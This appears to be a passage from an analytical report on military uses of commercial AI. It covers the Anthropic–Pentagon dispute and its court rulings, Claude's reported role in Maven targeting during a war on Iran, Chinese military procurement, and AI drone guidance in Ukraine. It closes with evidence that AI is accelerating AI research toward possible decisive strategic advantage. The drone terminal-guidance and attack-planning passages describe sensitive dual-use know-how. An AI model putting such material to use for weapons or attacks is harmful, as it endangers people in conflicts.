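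The leading laboratories later moved towards defence work voluntarily. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude the same year. In early 2025 Google gave up its promise not to use AI for weapons and surveillance, and its executives said that democracies should lead in AI. *DeepSeek and the reality check for military AI*, published by the Canadian peace organisation Project Ploughshares, describes this as American companies copying China's fusion of military and civilian industry. The Pentagon signed an agreement worth up to $200 million with OpenAI in June 2025, and similar ones with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July.

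These sums are too small to give the Pentagon much power as a customer. Anthropic's two-year agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent about that much on compute and infrastructure every day.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of what happened next. The military used a special version of Claude under looser rules than those for ordinary customers. These rules allowed offensive hacking and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the bans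 on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI. At a meeting on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but gave Anthropic three days to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label that Congress created in 2010 mainly to protect military systems from sabotage by foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without Anthropic's usage restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the label implies that Anthropic endangers national security, while using the Act implies that national security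 depends on it.

Dario Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. Amodei reportedly dismissed OpenAI's safety terms as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked.

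Hegseth's order threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of a contract would have, because many of its business customers also supply the Pentagon. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and the government offered no evidence against this. Yet officials were still negotiating a contract on 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, when his under secretary Emil Michael wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". Judge Lin took the email as further evidence that the government did not really regard Anthropic as a saboteur.

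Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts, and the courts disagreed.

| | Federal court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law that Hegseth used | A 2010 law on military systems | A 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| First decision | March: suspended the government's measures | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
| Main ruling | 27 August: measures unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 to 1 |
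| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October |

Judge Lin ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Officials had first claimed that the company might switch Claude off during an operation. After the evidence showed that Anthropic cannot reach a model once the military has installed it, the government argued that a future version might contain sabotage. It also conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands. The ruling left the Pentagon free to buy from another supplier.

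The appeals judges were much more willing to defer to Hegseth. In April they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September the majority found that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered necessary, as Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*. This fear has some basis, because developers shape a model's behaviour in training and tests can miss things, but the same is true of OpenAI and Google. The majority distinguished Anthropic by its refusal to allow two uses, and it rejected the claim of retaliation, according to Reuters' *US appeals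 court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, makes the general case for state control. It was the only outside group to file a brief for the government in the Washington case. AFPI accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but not that it may become part of military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". This is a reasonable principle for an elected government. But Anthropic's restrictions were weaker than a veto, because they existed only in the contract and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. The Pentagon's best evidence for a veto is Michael's account that Anthropic's leaders suggested in a meeting that officials could phone to request an exception.

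Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting it, and so did technology trade associations. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises Anthropic's argument that the September ruling leaves any American firm open to punishment for refusing a Pentagon demand.

For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use in defence work. As of 20 November, the full appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects that it will, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings by smaller panels in favour of the executive. The rest of the government has been less hostile. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began to deploy Mythos in April, while Amodei and the White House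 were in talks.

### Claude in the war on Iran

The American and Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February, the day after Trump's order. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Palantir's Maven system helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven was reportedly running Claude, which the six-month phase-out still allowed. According to Fox News, the military confirmed that it used advanced AI tools in the war and said people made the final decisions.

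One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports Palantir's reply that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (June 2026) reports that Amodei said he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that a human makes the final decision.

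His uncertainty is plausible, because Anthropic cannot see the military's prompts and so may not learn that a customer has broken its rules. It also cannot change or shut down an installed model. A company in this position can still influence the military through the contract and through how it trains the next model. The strikes may not have broken Anthropic's rules, which prohibited autonomous warfare but not the use of Claude to help people choose targets.

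### Can Chinese companies refuse?

American officials often say that Chinese companies have no such choice. China's policy of military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015, aims to let technology, people and money move freely between civilian and military industry. A 2017 law requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and a 2010 law lets the state requisition civilian resources for national defence. The government can also punish companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares to the public, ten days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. No Chinese court intervened, whereas a judge in San Francisco blocked many of the measures against Anthropic.

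The laws show what the state may demand, but military procurement records give a better idea of how it usually gets AI. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for the Georgetown research centre CSET, analysed 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military, the PLA, awarded in 2023 and 2024. Of the 1,560 organisations that won at least one contract, 338 won two or more.

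Eleven of the fifteen most successful organisations were still traditional suppliers, either state-owned companies or research institutes with defence ties, CSET reports. But nearly three-quarters of the 338 repeat winners were what the study calls nontraditional vendors, companies that report no state ownership. According to CSET's executive summary, they won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions. They averaged only about three contracts each over two years, so most were small suppliers to the army rather than companies built around military work.

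The PLA seems to attract these companies more than it commands them, since it would have less need to advertise and pay if it could order any company to work for it. Its requests for proposals describe sensitive projects in surprising detail, which CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* interprets as a likely attempt to reach commercial firms outside the defence industry. The state also offers subsidies and tax breaks to companies that adapt civilian products for military use, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Many vendors see defence as a growing market, although they still face barriers to entry.

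These records count against the idea that the PLA gets its AI mainly by compulsion, but they don't show that Chinese companies are free to refuse. They list only winners, so they leave out companies that never bid, and they don't show whether a winner felt pressure to take part. They also exclude secret contracts. No leading Chinese AI company is known to have publicly refused the PLA as Anthropic refused the Pentagon. This could be because companies fear the consequences, because they want the work, or because officials seldom ask them for something they dislike.

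A government may not need a developer's consent to use its open-weight model. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a PLA request for a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles. A contractor could download DeepSeek's weights and build that system without contacting the company. Such requests are therefore weak evidence that DeepSeek works for the PLA, though they are good evidence that the PLA wants its technology. The US military could use the same weights. Anthropic was able to bargain partly because it keeps its weights secret.

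### Would governments take control if the stakes rose?

Governments have taken control of private industry when they thought national survival was at stake. In early 1942 the United States stopped the production of civilian cars, and Detroit's manufacturers built tanks, trucks and bombers until the war ended. They remained private companies throughout, so private ownership alone would not protect AI companies from similar orders.

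The dispute with Anthropic partly supports the view that states become more forceful as AI becomes more useful to them. The government let Google leave Maven in 2018, when the programme was still small. Eight years later it tried to cut Anthropic off from every company that supplied the military. A judge in San Francisco blocked that order, but appeals judges in Washington cited the war when they refused to suspend the narrower supply-chain designation. Even so, the pressure did not work. Anthropic kept its two restrictions, Hegseth never used the Defense Production Act, and other agencies adopted the company's next model.

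The Pentagon had less need for compulsion because it had alternatives. Hegseth told Anthropic that he could choose from many other vendors, and OpenAI's agreement soon confirmed this. The large number of companies creates more contestants with their own aims, but it also makes each company easier for a government to replace. Even so, The Decoder reports that the CSET researchers who studied Chinese requests think conflicts with companies like Anthropic weaken the American position.

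Government control would face a harder test if only one company had a capability that its government considered vital, and that company refused to provide it. The closest case was Anthropic's Mythos model in spring 2026, but Anthropic offered it to government partners willingly, so the state's power to take it was not tested. Even a successful order might get the government only the existing model, because developing new ones requires ideas from researchers, who can resign. A car maker's managers, by comparison, could tell workers which parts to assemble.

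Nearly all the leading AI companies are American or Chinese, so if both governments took control of their companies, the competitors at the frontier would be two governments instead of several companies. Today the companies choose most of what they build and which customers to pursue, though Washington and Beijing can block some sales and punish companies for some refusals to cooperate. Other governments can regulate what these companies sell within their borders, but they cannot order them to build a model or to withhold one from a rival.

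## Which militaries can turn commercial AI into power?

An army can get AI without controlling the company that made it, by buying access to a model, downloading open weights or paying a contractor to adapt them. How much this helps in a war depends on what the army does with the AI, and armies with the same technology have often got very different results.

### The same technology, different results

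One of Horowitz's examples in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* is Prussia. In the mid-nineteenth century, every country in Europe gained access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time. Prussia was the first to combine them, which let it gather and move large forces faster than its enemies. It beat Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71. Other armies then reorganised in the same way, so Prussia's lead was temporary.

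The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918. It was the best in the world at fighting with battleships, so at first it used carriers mainly for aircraft that helped battleships find and hit their targets. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and saw that a carrier could be a mobile airfield whose aircraft attacked the enemy directly. Even navies that understood this found it hard to use carriers this way. The Soviet Union tried for decades and failed, and in 2018 China's navy was only starting to become competent after twenty years of work.

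Germany's victory over Britain and France in 1940 also came from a better plan for using weapons that all three had. A better plan can win a campaign, but a long war also depends on industry, and Germany eventually lost to countries that could build far more weapons.

These examples show that how well a military uses a technology can matter more than whether it has it, though not always. Japan could not have made up for its lack of an atomic bomb in 1945 with better tactics.

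### Can rivals copy complex weapons?

Horowitz's adoption capacity theory attributes such differences to money and willingness to reorganise. Two other theories put more weight on engineering. Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* that weapons have become so complex that copying the best ones is harder than it used to be, despite globalisation and cyber-espionage. They compare Germany's naval rivalry with Britain before the First World War with China's attempt to match American stealth fighters. China had much more access to foreign technology than Germany did, through trade, investment and spying, but it had more trouble catching up.

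In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* (Gady, 2019), Mauro Gilli explained why advanced weapons are hard to copy. A modern weapon has hundreds of thousands of components, and a tiny fault in one, such as a cooling hole of slightly the wrong size or an error in the flight software, can destroy an aircraft. Stolen designs may be out of date and may not explain how to put the parts together. Much of that knowledge is tacit, learned by engineers and workers through experience and never written down. China had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on them in the previous decade, yet its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests.

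The theory has gaps. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) objects that the Gillis say little about the arms trade, through which countries can buy weapons they cannot copy. China has also done better with precision-guided weapons than with stealth, so the difficulty of copying varies widely by weapon.

The Gillis wrote about aircraft and ships, but their argument fairly clearly applies to AI too. An army may download a good model in an afternoon and then need years to build a reliable system that connects it to sensors, radios and weapons. The countries with the most experience building such systems would keep their advantage, even if everyone had the same model.

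The argument applies less to cheap, simple weapons, which the Gillis underestimated in 2019. Mauro Gilli told Gady that the debate on drone warfare had "almost completely faded away". He said drones were vulnerable to basic countermeasures, hard to build reliably and dependent on communications that most countries lacked. Within a few years, Russia and Ukraine were attacking each other with enormous numbers of cheap drones. But he was right about countermeasures. Both armies rely heavily on jamming to stop small drones, and they now use AI to get past it.

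### Electricity and the engineers behind an army

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks the important question is how widely a general-purpose technology spreads through a country's economy. He told Wang (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, that the leading countries in past industrial revolutions were the ones that used the technology in many industries and trained enough people to work with it, whether or not they had a monopoly on the newest inventions.

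*Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) applies this idea to armed forces and tests it on electricity. Electricity changed war through many separate uses, including searchlights, telegraphs, radio and faster firing of naval guns. It also helped factories produce more weapons. The change was slow. Factories had their first practical generators in the 1870s but did not get the full benefit until the 1920s, after they had changed their layout. The US Navy could have used radio in 1899 but took about 15 years to adopt it fully, because senior officers feared losing their authority at sea to headquarters on land.

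Ding and Dafoe's main evidence is a comparison of Britain and Russia. Britain had a strong electrical industry, and in the First World War it became very good at intercepting enemy radio messages. Russia's army tried hard to modernise by training scientists, paying for research and buying more electrical equipment than anyone else in the country. But Russia had few electrical engineers and depended on foreign suppliers for important parts. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of Russia's two main armies had only twenty-five telephones, and the Germans could listen to its marching orders. The Germans took about 100,000 Russian prisoners.

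Ding and Dafoe looked at submarines to check whether Russia lagged simply because it was poorer or because its officers disliked new technology. Submarines need a small group of specialists instead of a broad industry. Russia was much closer to Britain in submarines than in electrical equipment, which supports their explanation. Still, this is one comparison between two countries, and other mistakes contributed to the defeat at Tannenberg.

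Ding and Dafoe disagree with Horowitz's suggestion that commercial AI might narrow the gaps between armies. They argue that buying one generator did not electrify an army, and that countries with a large AI industry will pull ahead because their armies can draw on it. They expect ordinary engineers, who can adapt a model to hundreds of jobs, to matter more than a few brilliant researchers. According to The Wire China, Ding thinks the United States is better than China at spreading important technologies. China's large lead in factory robots is evidence against this, at least in manufacturing.

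If AI follows the timetable of electricity, its largest military effects will not come until around the 2050s, though Ding and Dafoe allow that adoption may now be faster. That forecast already looks too slow for hacking and drones, but a few early successes do not refute the theory, since navies had searchlights decades before electricity changed the rest of their work.

### How far commercial AI carries over

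All three theories allow for large differences between uses of AI. Commercial AI can do some military jobs almost unchanged, while other jobs have no close civilian equivalent. The table starts with the jobs where an army has to add the least to commercial AI. Horowitz's article discusses image recognition and battle management, and the placement of the other uses is a judgement based on later evidence.

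| Military use | Closest civilian use | What an army has to add | How far commercial AI carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Translation apps | Slang, code words and poor recordings | Very far |
| Image recognition | Tagging photographs | Pictures of military targets, some in camouflage | Very far |
| Planning and supply | Office assistants, delivery routes | Secret data and checks by officers | Far |
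| Cyber operations | Programming and security testing | Access to the target and skilled operators | Far, but unevenly |
| Guiding drones despite jamming | Object tracking in cameras | Sturdy, light hardware and ways to recognise decoys | Partly |
| Battle management | Running a whole factory, at most | Links to weapons and sensors, and the ability to continue after losses | Little |

Commercial AI carries over unevenly to cyber operations because a model can be good at ordinary programming but much worse at breaking into computers, as tests of China's Kimi K3 showed. Drone swarms are at the bottom of the table. Horowitz explains that a civilian drone display is poor preparation for combat because a military swarm has to work with satellites, crewed aircraft and other sensors, and change its plan when the enemy shoots some of its drones down.

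An army with little money or expertise can therefore get useful help from AI in its offices and intelligence units quite quickly. The Gillis' argument applies most strongly to the lower rows of the table, because there the model is only one part of a complicated weapon.

### Open-weight models in uniform

Armed forces keep much of their information on networks without an internet connection. A company can install a closed model on such a network, as Anthropic did for the Pentagon, but it can also refuse to serve a particular military. An army can install an open-weight model without anyone's permission and retrain the model on its own records.

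In 2024, Chinese researchers, some of them from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, described ChatBIT, an early military adaptation of commercial AI. They had retrained a version of Meta's open-weight Llama model to answer military questions. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Meta had no practical way to enforce it. Meta soon changed its policy to let American defence agencies and their contractors use Llama.

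DeepSeek's models made the option more attractive. Project Ploughshares reports that, soon after R1 appeared, Chinese military analysts claimed that DeepSeek's models could already perform many military functions. Such claims, like the PLA's requests to suppliers, are good evidence of interest but weak evidence of how the models would perform in war.

Large language models are too big to run on a small drone. Kimi K3 needs at least 18 data-centre chips, while a program that follows a tank in a video can run on a computer the size of a hand. Open-weight language models are therefore likely to be useful first at headquarters, for summarising reports, translating messages and drafting plans. The AI on drones mostly comes from the older and much smaller field of image recognition.

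### Russia and Ukraine

The war between Russia and Ukraine gives the best evidence of what AI adds to a weapon. Pilots steer small attack drones using video that the drones send back by radio. Defenders jam the signal, so the pilot often loses the picture just before the drone arrives. With AI terminal guidance, the pilot marks a target on the screen while the link still works. A small computer on the drone then finds the same object in each new video frame and steers towards it. Jamming cannot stop the attack at this stage because the drone no longer needs the radio.

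Use of this guidance is growing, and the Ukrainian news site LB.ua reported in October 2026 that jamming may be losing its effect. It also discussed dummy targets, which may fool the software instead. *Без GPS і постійного зв’язку* (2026), an article from the Ukrainian news agency УНН, reports that AI helps drones and missiles navigate under jamming but cannot yet fully replace the operator.

Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, an army would need an average of 1.3 drones for each hit instead of nearly seven, so the same stock would produce five times as many hits. The real gain is probably smaller, because much of the information behind the estimate comes from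 people who build or use the drones, and because the enemy responds.

AI also helps to find targets. Ukraine's Avengers system searches drone video and flagged about 12,000 Russian targets a week in 2024, according to Kempkey and colleagues. The system may flag the same vehicle several times, and Ukraine cannot attack everything it sees. Russia's Lancet attack drones carry small Nvidia computers that recognise targets near the end of their flight. By 2025, some Ukrainian units were using groups of drones that coordinated an attack with each other after one operator had chosen the target.

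Figures for drones as a whole are much larger and easy to misread. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports that Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said drones account for 95 per cent of battlefield strikes. StrategyPage's *Winning* (2026) claims that Ukrainian drones hit more than 200,000 Russian targets in June 2026 alone. Neither figure separates drones with AI from those a person steers all the way. Also in June 2026, the Ukrainian outlet 24 Kanal credited a new generation of jam-resistant AI drones with turning the war in Ukraine's favour. These drones may well have helped, but the outlet belongs to one side of the war, and the effect of AI is hard to separate from that of longer range or larger numbers.

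Neither army has handed the choice of targets to machines on a large scale. In *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) thinks hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous drones could be operating on a battlefield within the next few years. In *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war*, Kakissis (2026) reports that President Volodymyr Zelenskyy warned that AI could be leading battlefield decisions by 2027.

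The war fits parts of each theory. Kempkey and colleagues report that it has shortened the development of new systems from years to months, so a system that took an army two years to develop would counter something the enemy no longer uses. This supports Horowitz's emphasis on organisation. The weapons are also simple enough for each side to copy the other's ideas, as the Gillis' argument implies. The war has so far given less support to Ding's theory, because Russia depends on foreign electronics, as it did in 1914, but this time it has been able to keep importing them.

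### Parts, designs and workers

Most of those imports come from China. Kempkey and colleagues cite an estimate that China supplies 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones. Russia also makes drones of Iranian design at Alabuga, an industrial zone east of Moscow, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers there. Iran learns how its designs perform in Ukraine and can use that knowledge to improve the drones it later gives to Hezbollah in Lebanon and the Houthis in Yemen. Kempkey and colleagues write that the four countries also cooperate to evade sanctions.

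These exchanges mainly involve electronics, factory work and experience, and none of the figures measures AI transfers. A North Korean worker who assembles drones at Alabuga gains valuable knowledge of mass production but not necessarily of the software.

Kempkey and colleagues are also cautious about how far regional wars drive military AI. They acknowledge that much of today's spending on autonomous systems may owe little to any particular war, since armies might have modernised anyway. They are confident about the direction of the effects they describe, but not the size. They also point out that cheap drones in Ukraine inflict ruinous losses on massed tank attacks. If AI mostly helps defenders, its spread could make some wars less tempting to start.

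### Israel and Iran

By 2018 Israel was already paying for software to predict rocket launches and analyse video, as Horowitz noted, and it later turned to commercial AI on a large scale. The Associated Press found that in March 2024, during the war in Gaza, the Israeli military used AI from Microsoft and OpenAI nearly 200 times as much as it had just before the Hamas attack of October 2023. This left it dependent on companies that could withdraw their services. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of its services to an Israeli intelligence unit after reports that the unit had used them for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

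Iran has concentrated on missiles and cheap long-range drones. Most of the drones fly to coordinates set before launch and need little or no AI. In April 2024 Iran launched more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel, but Israel, the United States and other partners intercepted nearly all of them using expensive defences.

The war of 2026 was harder for the United States. Scharre (2026) writes that American technological dominance is waning because affordable drones and AI let smaller states and armed groups "punch above their weight". This argument is strong for drones but weaker for AI, since the best-documented use of AI in the war was the American Maven system, which helped choose targets.

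Israel and Iran would arm against each other whatever happened between the United States and China. But so far their contest has set Israel's AI against Iran's large numbers of simple weapons, and much of that AI comes from American companies.

### India, Pakistan and the two Koreas

India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025 and used drones against each other on a large scale for the first time. India said Pakistan sent 300 to 400 drones in one night, some of them Turkish. India used Israeli-designed attack drones, and Pakistan flew Chinese fighter jets. There is little public evidence that AI affected the result.

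The rivalry between India and Pakistan is old, but it is no longer easy to separate from the one between the United States and China. Kempkey and colleagues note that great powers are on opposite sides of it for the first time, with China supporting Pakistan and the United States closer to India. India also has to prepare for a war with China. If China's army adopts better AI, India has a reason to respond, and Pakistan may then respond to India.

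South Korea has a strong electronics industry and a falling number of young men to conscript, so it has both the means and a motive to replace soldiers with machines. North Korea has neither advanced chip factories nor easy access to foreign ones. Its state media reported in March 2025 that Kim Jong Un had watched tests of AI-equipped attack drones, but outsiders could not check what the AI did. Russia could do more to advance North Korea's military AI than the country's own laboratories if it shares what it has learned in Ukraine. For now, South Korea is so far ahead in AI that the two countries are hardly in a race.

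### Armed groups

Armed groups have been quick to use commercial drones. Mexican drug cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. Ukrainian investigators later looked into reports that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly attack drones, but Kempkey and colleagues point out that such training cannot explain the earlier growth. In Syria, Ukraine reportedly provided about 150 drones and about 20 operators to Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the Islamist group that led the overthrow of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. The group had made its own drones since 2019, and the aid seems to have played only a modest part.

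These groups gained human skill, not AI, and nobody has observed any force using a fully autonomous swarm in combat. The Gillis' point about tacit knowledge helps explain the delay. A group can download a model or order a drone, but it learns to avoid jamming and hit a moving vehicle mainly from people who have done it.

Individuals have used chatbots to help plan attacks, and asking a chatbot avoids the risk of confiding in an informer. Kempkey and colleagues expect chatbots to increase both the number of attempts and the share that succeed. They are less sure that chatbots will make attacks more destructive, because a plotter still has to obtain materials and act without attracting attention. For the same reason, sophisticated attacks did not become much more common during the decades when anyone could find bomb-making instructions.

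Terminal guidance may spread sooner than these larger dangers, because it needs only a cheap computer and software that thousands of engineers can now write. A group that buys drones with guidance installed would need less skill than the cartels' pilots need today.

### Local quarrels and foreign suppliers

A regional race could be separate from the race between the United States and China in its motive, its supplies or both. The table compares the cases on each point.

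| Rivalry | Would continue without US–China competition? | Main outside help | Evidence of a race in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia and Ukraine | Yes | Chinese electronics, Western chips and aid | Strong |
| Israel and Iran | Yes | American weapons and cloud services for Israel | One-sided |
| India and Pakistan | Yes, but India also arms against China | Chinese, Israeli, Turkish and Western weapons | Weak |
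| North and South Korea | Yes | Russia for the North, the United States for the South | Weak so far |
| Armed groups and their enemies | Yes, in most cases | Commercial drones and state sponsors | Very weak |

Only Russia and Ukraine are clearly in an AI race of their own, with each side changing its weapons in response to what the other did a few months earlier. The two largest powers supply much of the equipment for that race but did not start it. If both stopped selling parts, production would fall sharply, particularly in Russia, but both armies would still know how to write the software. In the other cases, the hostility is local, but AI has so far added less to it than ordinary missiles and drones have.

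Other countries' wars and weapons also influence the United States. American officials have used the fighting in Ukraine to justify their huge request for drones. The United States also captured one of Iran's Shahed attack drones, reverse-engineered it and produced its own version, called LUCAS, for its forces in the Middle East. Iran, with a small fraction of America's money and compute, had made a weapon that the world's strongest military thought worth copying. But it did so with cheap engineering, and no country outside the leading two has yet done the same with a frontier model.

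## Could a decisive lead turn many races into one?

Russia and Ukraine copy each other's drone software within months, so neither keeps a lead for long. The strongest argument for a single race is that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, could end this pattern. A small lead might then grow into a decisive strategic advantage before rivals could copy it. In 2018, Horowitz doubted that AI competition would have such an end point, but he thought a contest between two sides would be most pressing if countries were competing to build general AI.

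A decisive strategic advantage requires much more than a lead. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, but it still could not dictate to the Soviet Union. For AI to give its owner a decisive advantage, it would have to speed up AI research, the speed-up would have to compound, and the leader would have to pull away before others copied its advances. Better AI would also have to give its owner power over rivals that have nuclear weapons.

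### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The best evidence comes from Anthropic, where METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4 times. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

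Outsiders cannot check that figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently thinks rivals could use what it knows, so the redactions are also a small piece of evidence that the knowledge behind a lead can spread to rivals.

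Self-improving AI may not be needed to explain why Anthropic's progress doubled in speed in late 2025. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread of short posts that continues today, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later. METR's redacted evidence may rule this out, but the public evidence does not.

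OpenAI has published a different kind of evidence, its figures for pretraining loss. This loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) released the figures even though they show competitors where the company stands. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), a METR analysis of 13 models, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

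A less dramatic explanation for this break comes from gw (2026), who argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research all at once. This fits fairly well with Mowshowitz's (2026) observation, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 and then fell sharply. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may come from how OpenAI measured it.

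Broader measures of ability show no similar break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis, in a note of 5 December, that models differ in how much they benefit from writing longer answers. Loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out, so it can miss progress as well as exaggerate it.

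Google DeepMind has given mixed evidence on whether AI is speeding up its progress. In October it reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026), its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. The laboratory attributed the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment. Yet on 29 November its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

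Both statements could be true. Kavukcuoglu was talking about AI that helps scientists design, train and debug new models. That help could be very valuable without changing the pace, if it only offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The October report deserves more weight on the question of pace because it gives measurements.

AI also remains much better at helping researchers than at replacing them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test that asked AI agents to discover a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen. The agents ran experiments costing thousands of dollars, but their best result was only 15 per cent of the human researchers' improvement. The test covers a single discovery, so it is a rough guide. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) likewise describes agents that speed up research but perform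 unevenly.

### When does a speed-up compound?

A doubling of progress requires a much larger increase in research work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Suppose each used to contribute half. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast to double the total. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple formula,

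research effort = √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same compute, tripling the effort therefore takes nine times the labour. Cotra raises this to about ten times because researchers use up the easiest ideas first. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close. But people may overestimate how much a tool helps them, and the formula assumes that labour and compute matter equally.

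New ideas get harder to find, which also works against compounding. Because the human workforce grows at roughly its old rate, AI has to contribute more and more just to keep progress at the new pace. Progress will keep accelerating only if AI's contribution grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) breaks the feedback loop into three links. Better models provide more research labour, more labour produces more research, and more research produces better models. METR's findings greatly strengthened Davidson's belief in the first link but changed his view of the second much less, because a shortage of compute for experiments could still become a bottleneck. The near-doubling at Anthropic counts against the strongest version of this bottleneck argument, that extra labour achieves little unless compute also grows faster.

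Some methods may also work only in larger training runs, which would make progress depend on the supply of chips and electricity. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns, but Anthropic redacted that analysis as well. Davidson considers runaway progress more likely than before but "far from inevitable". Even without runaway progress, he expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times as fast.

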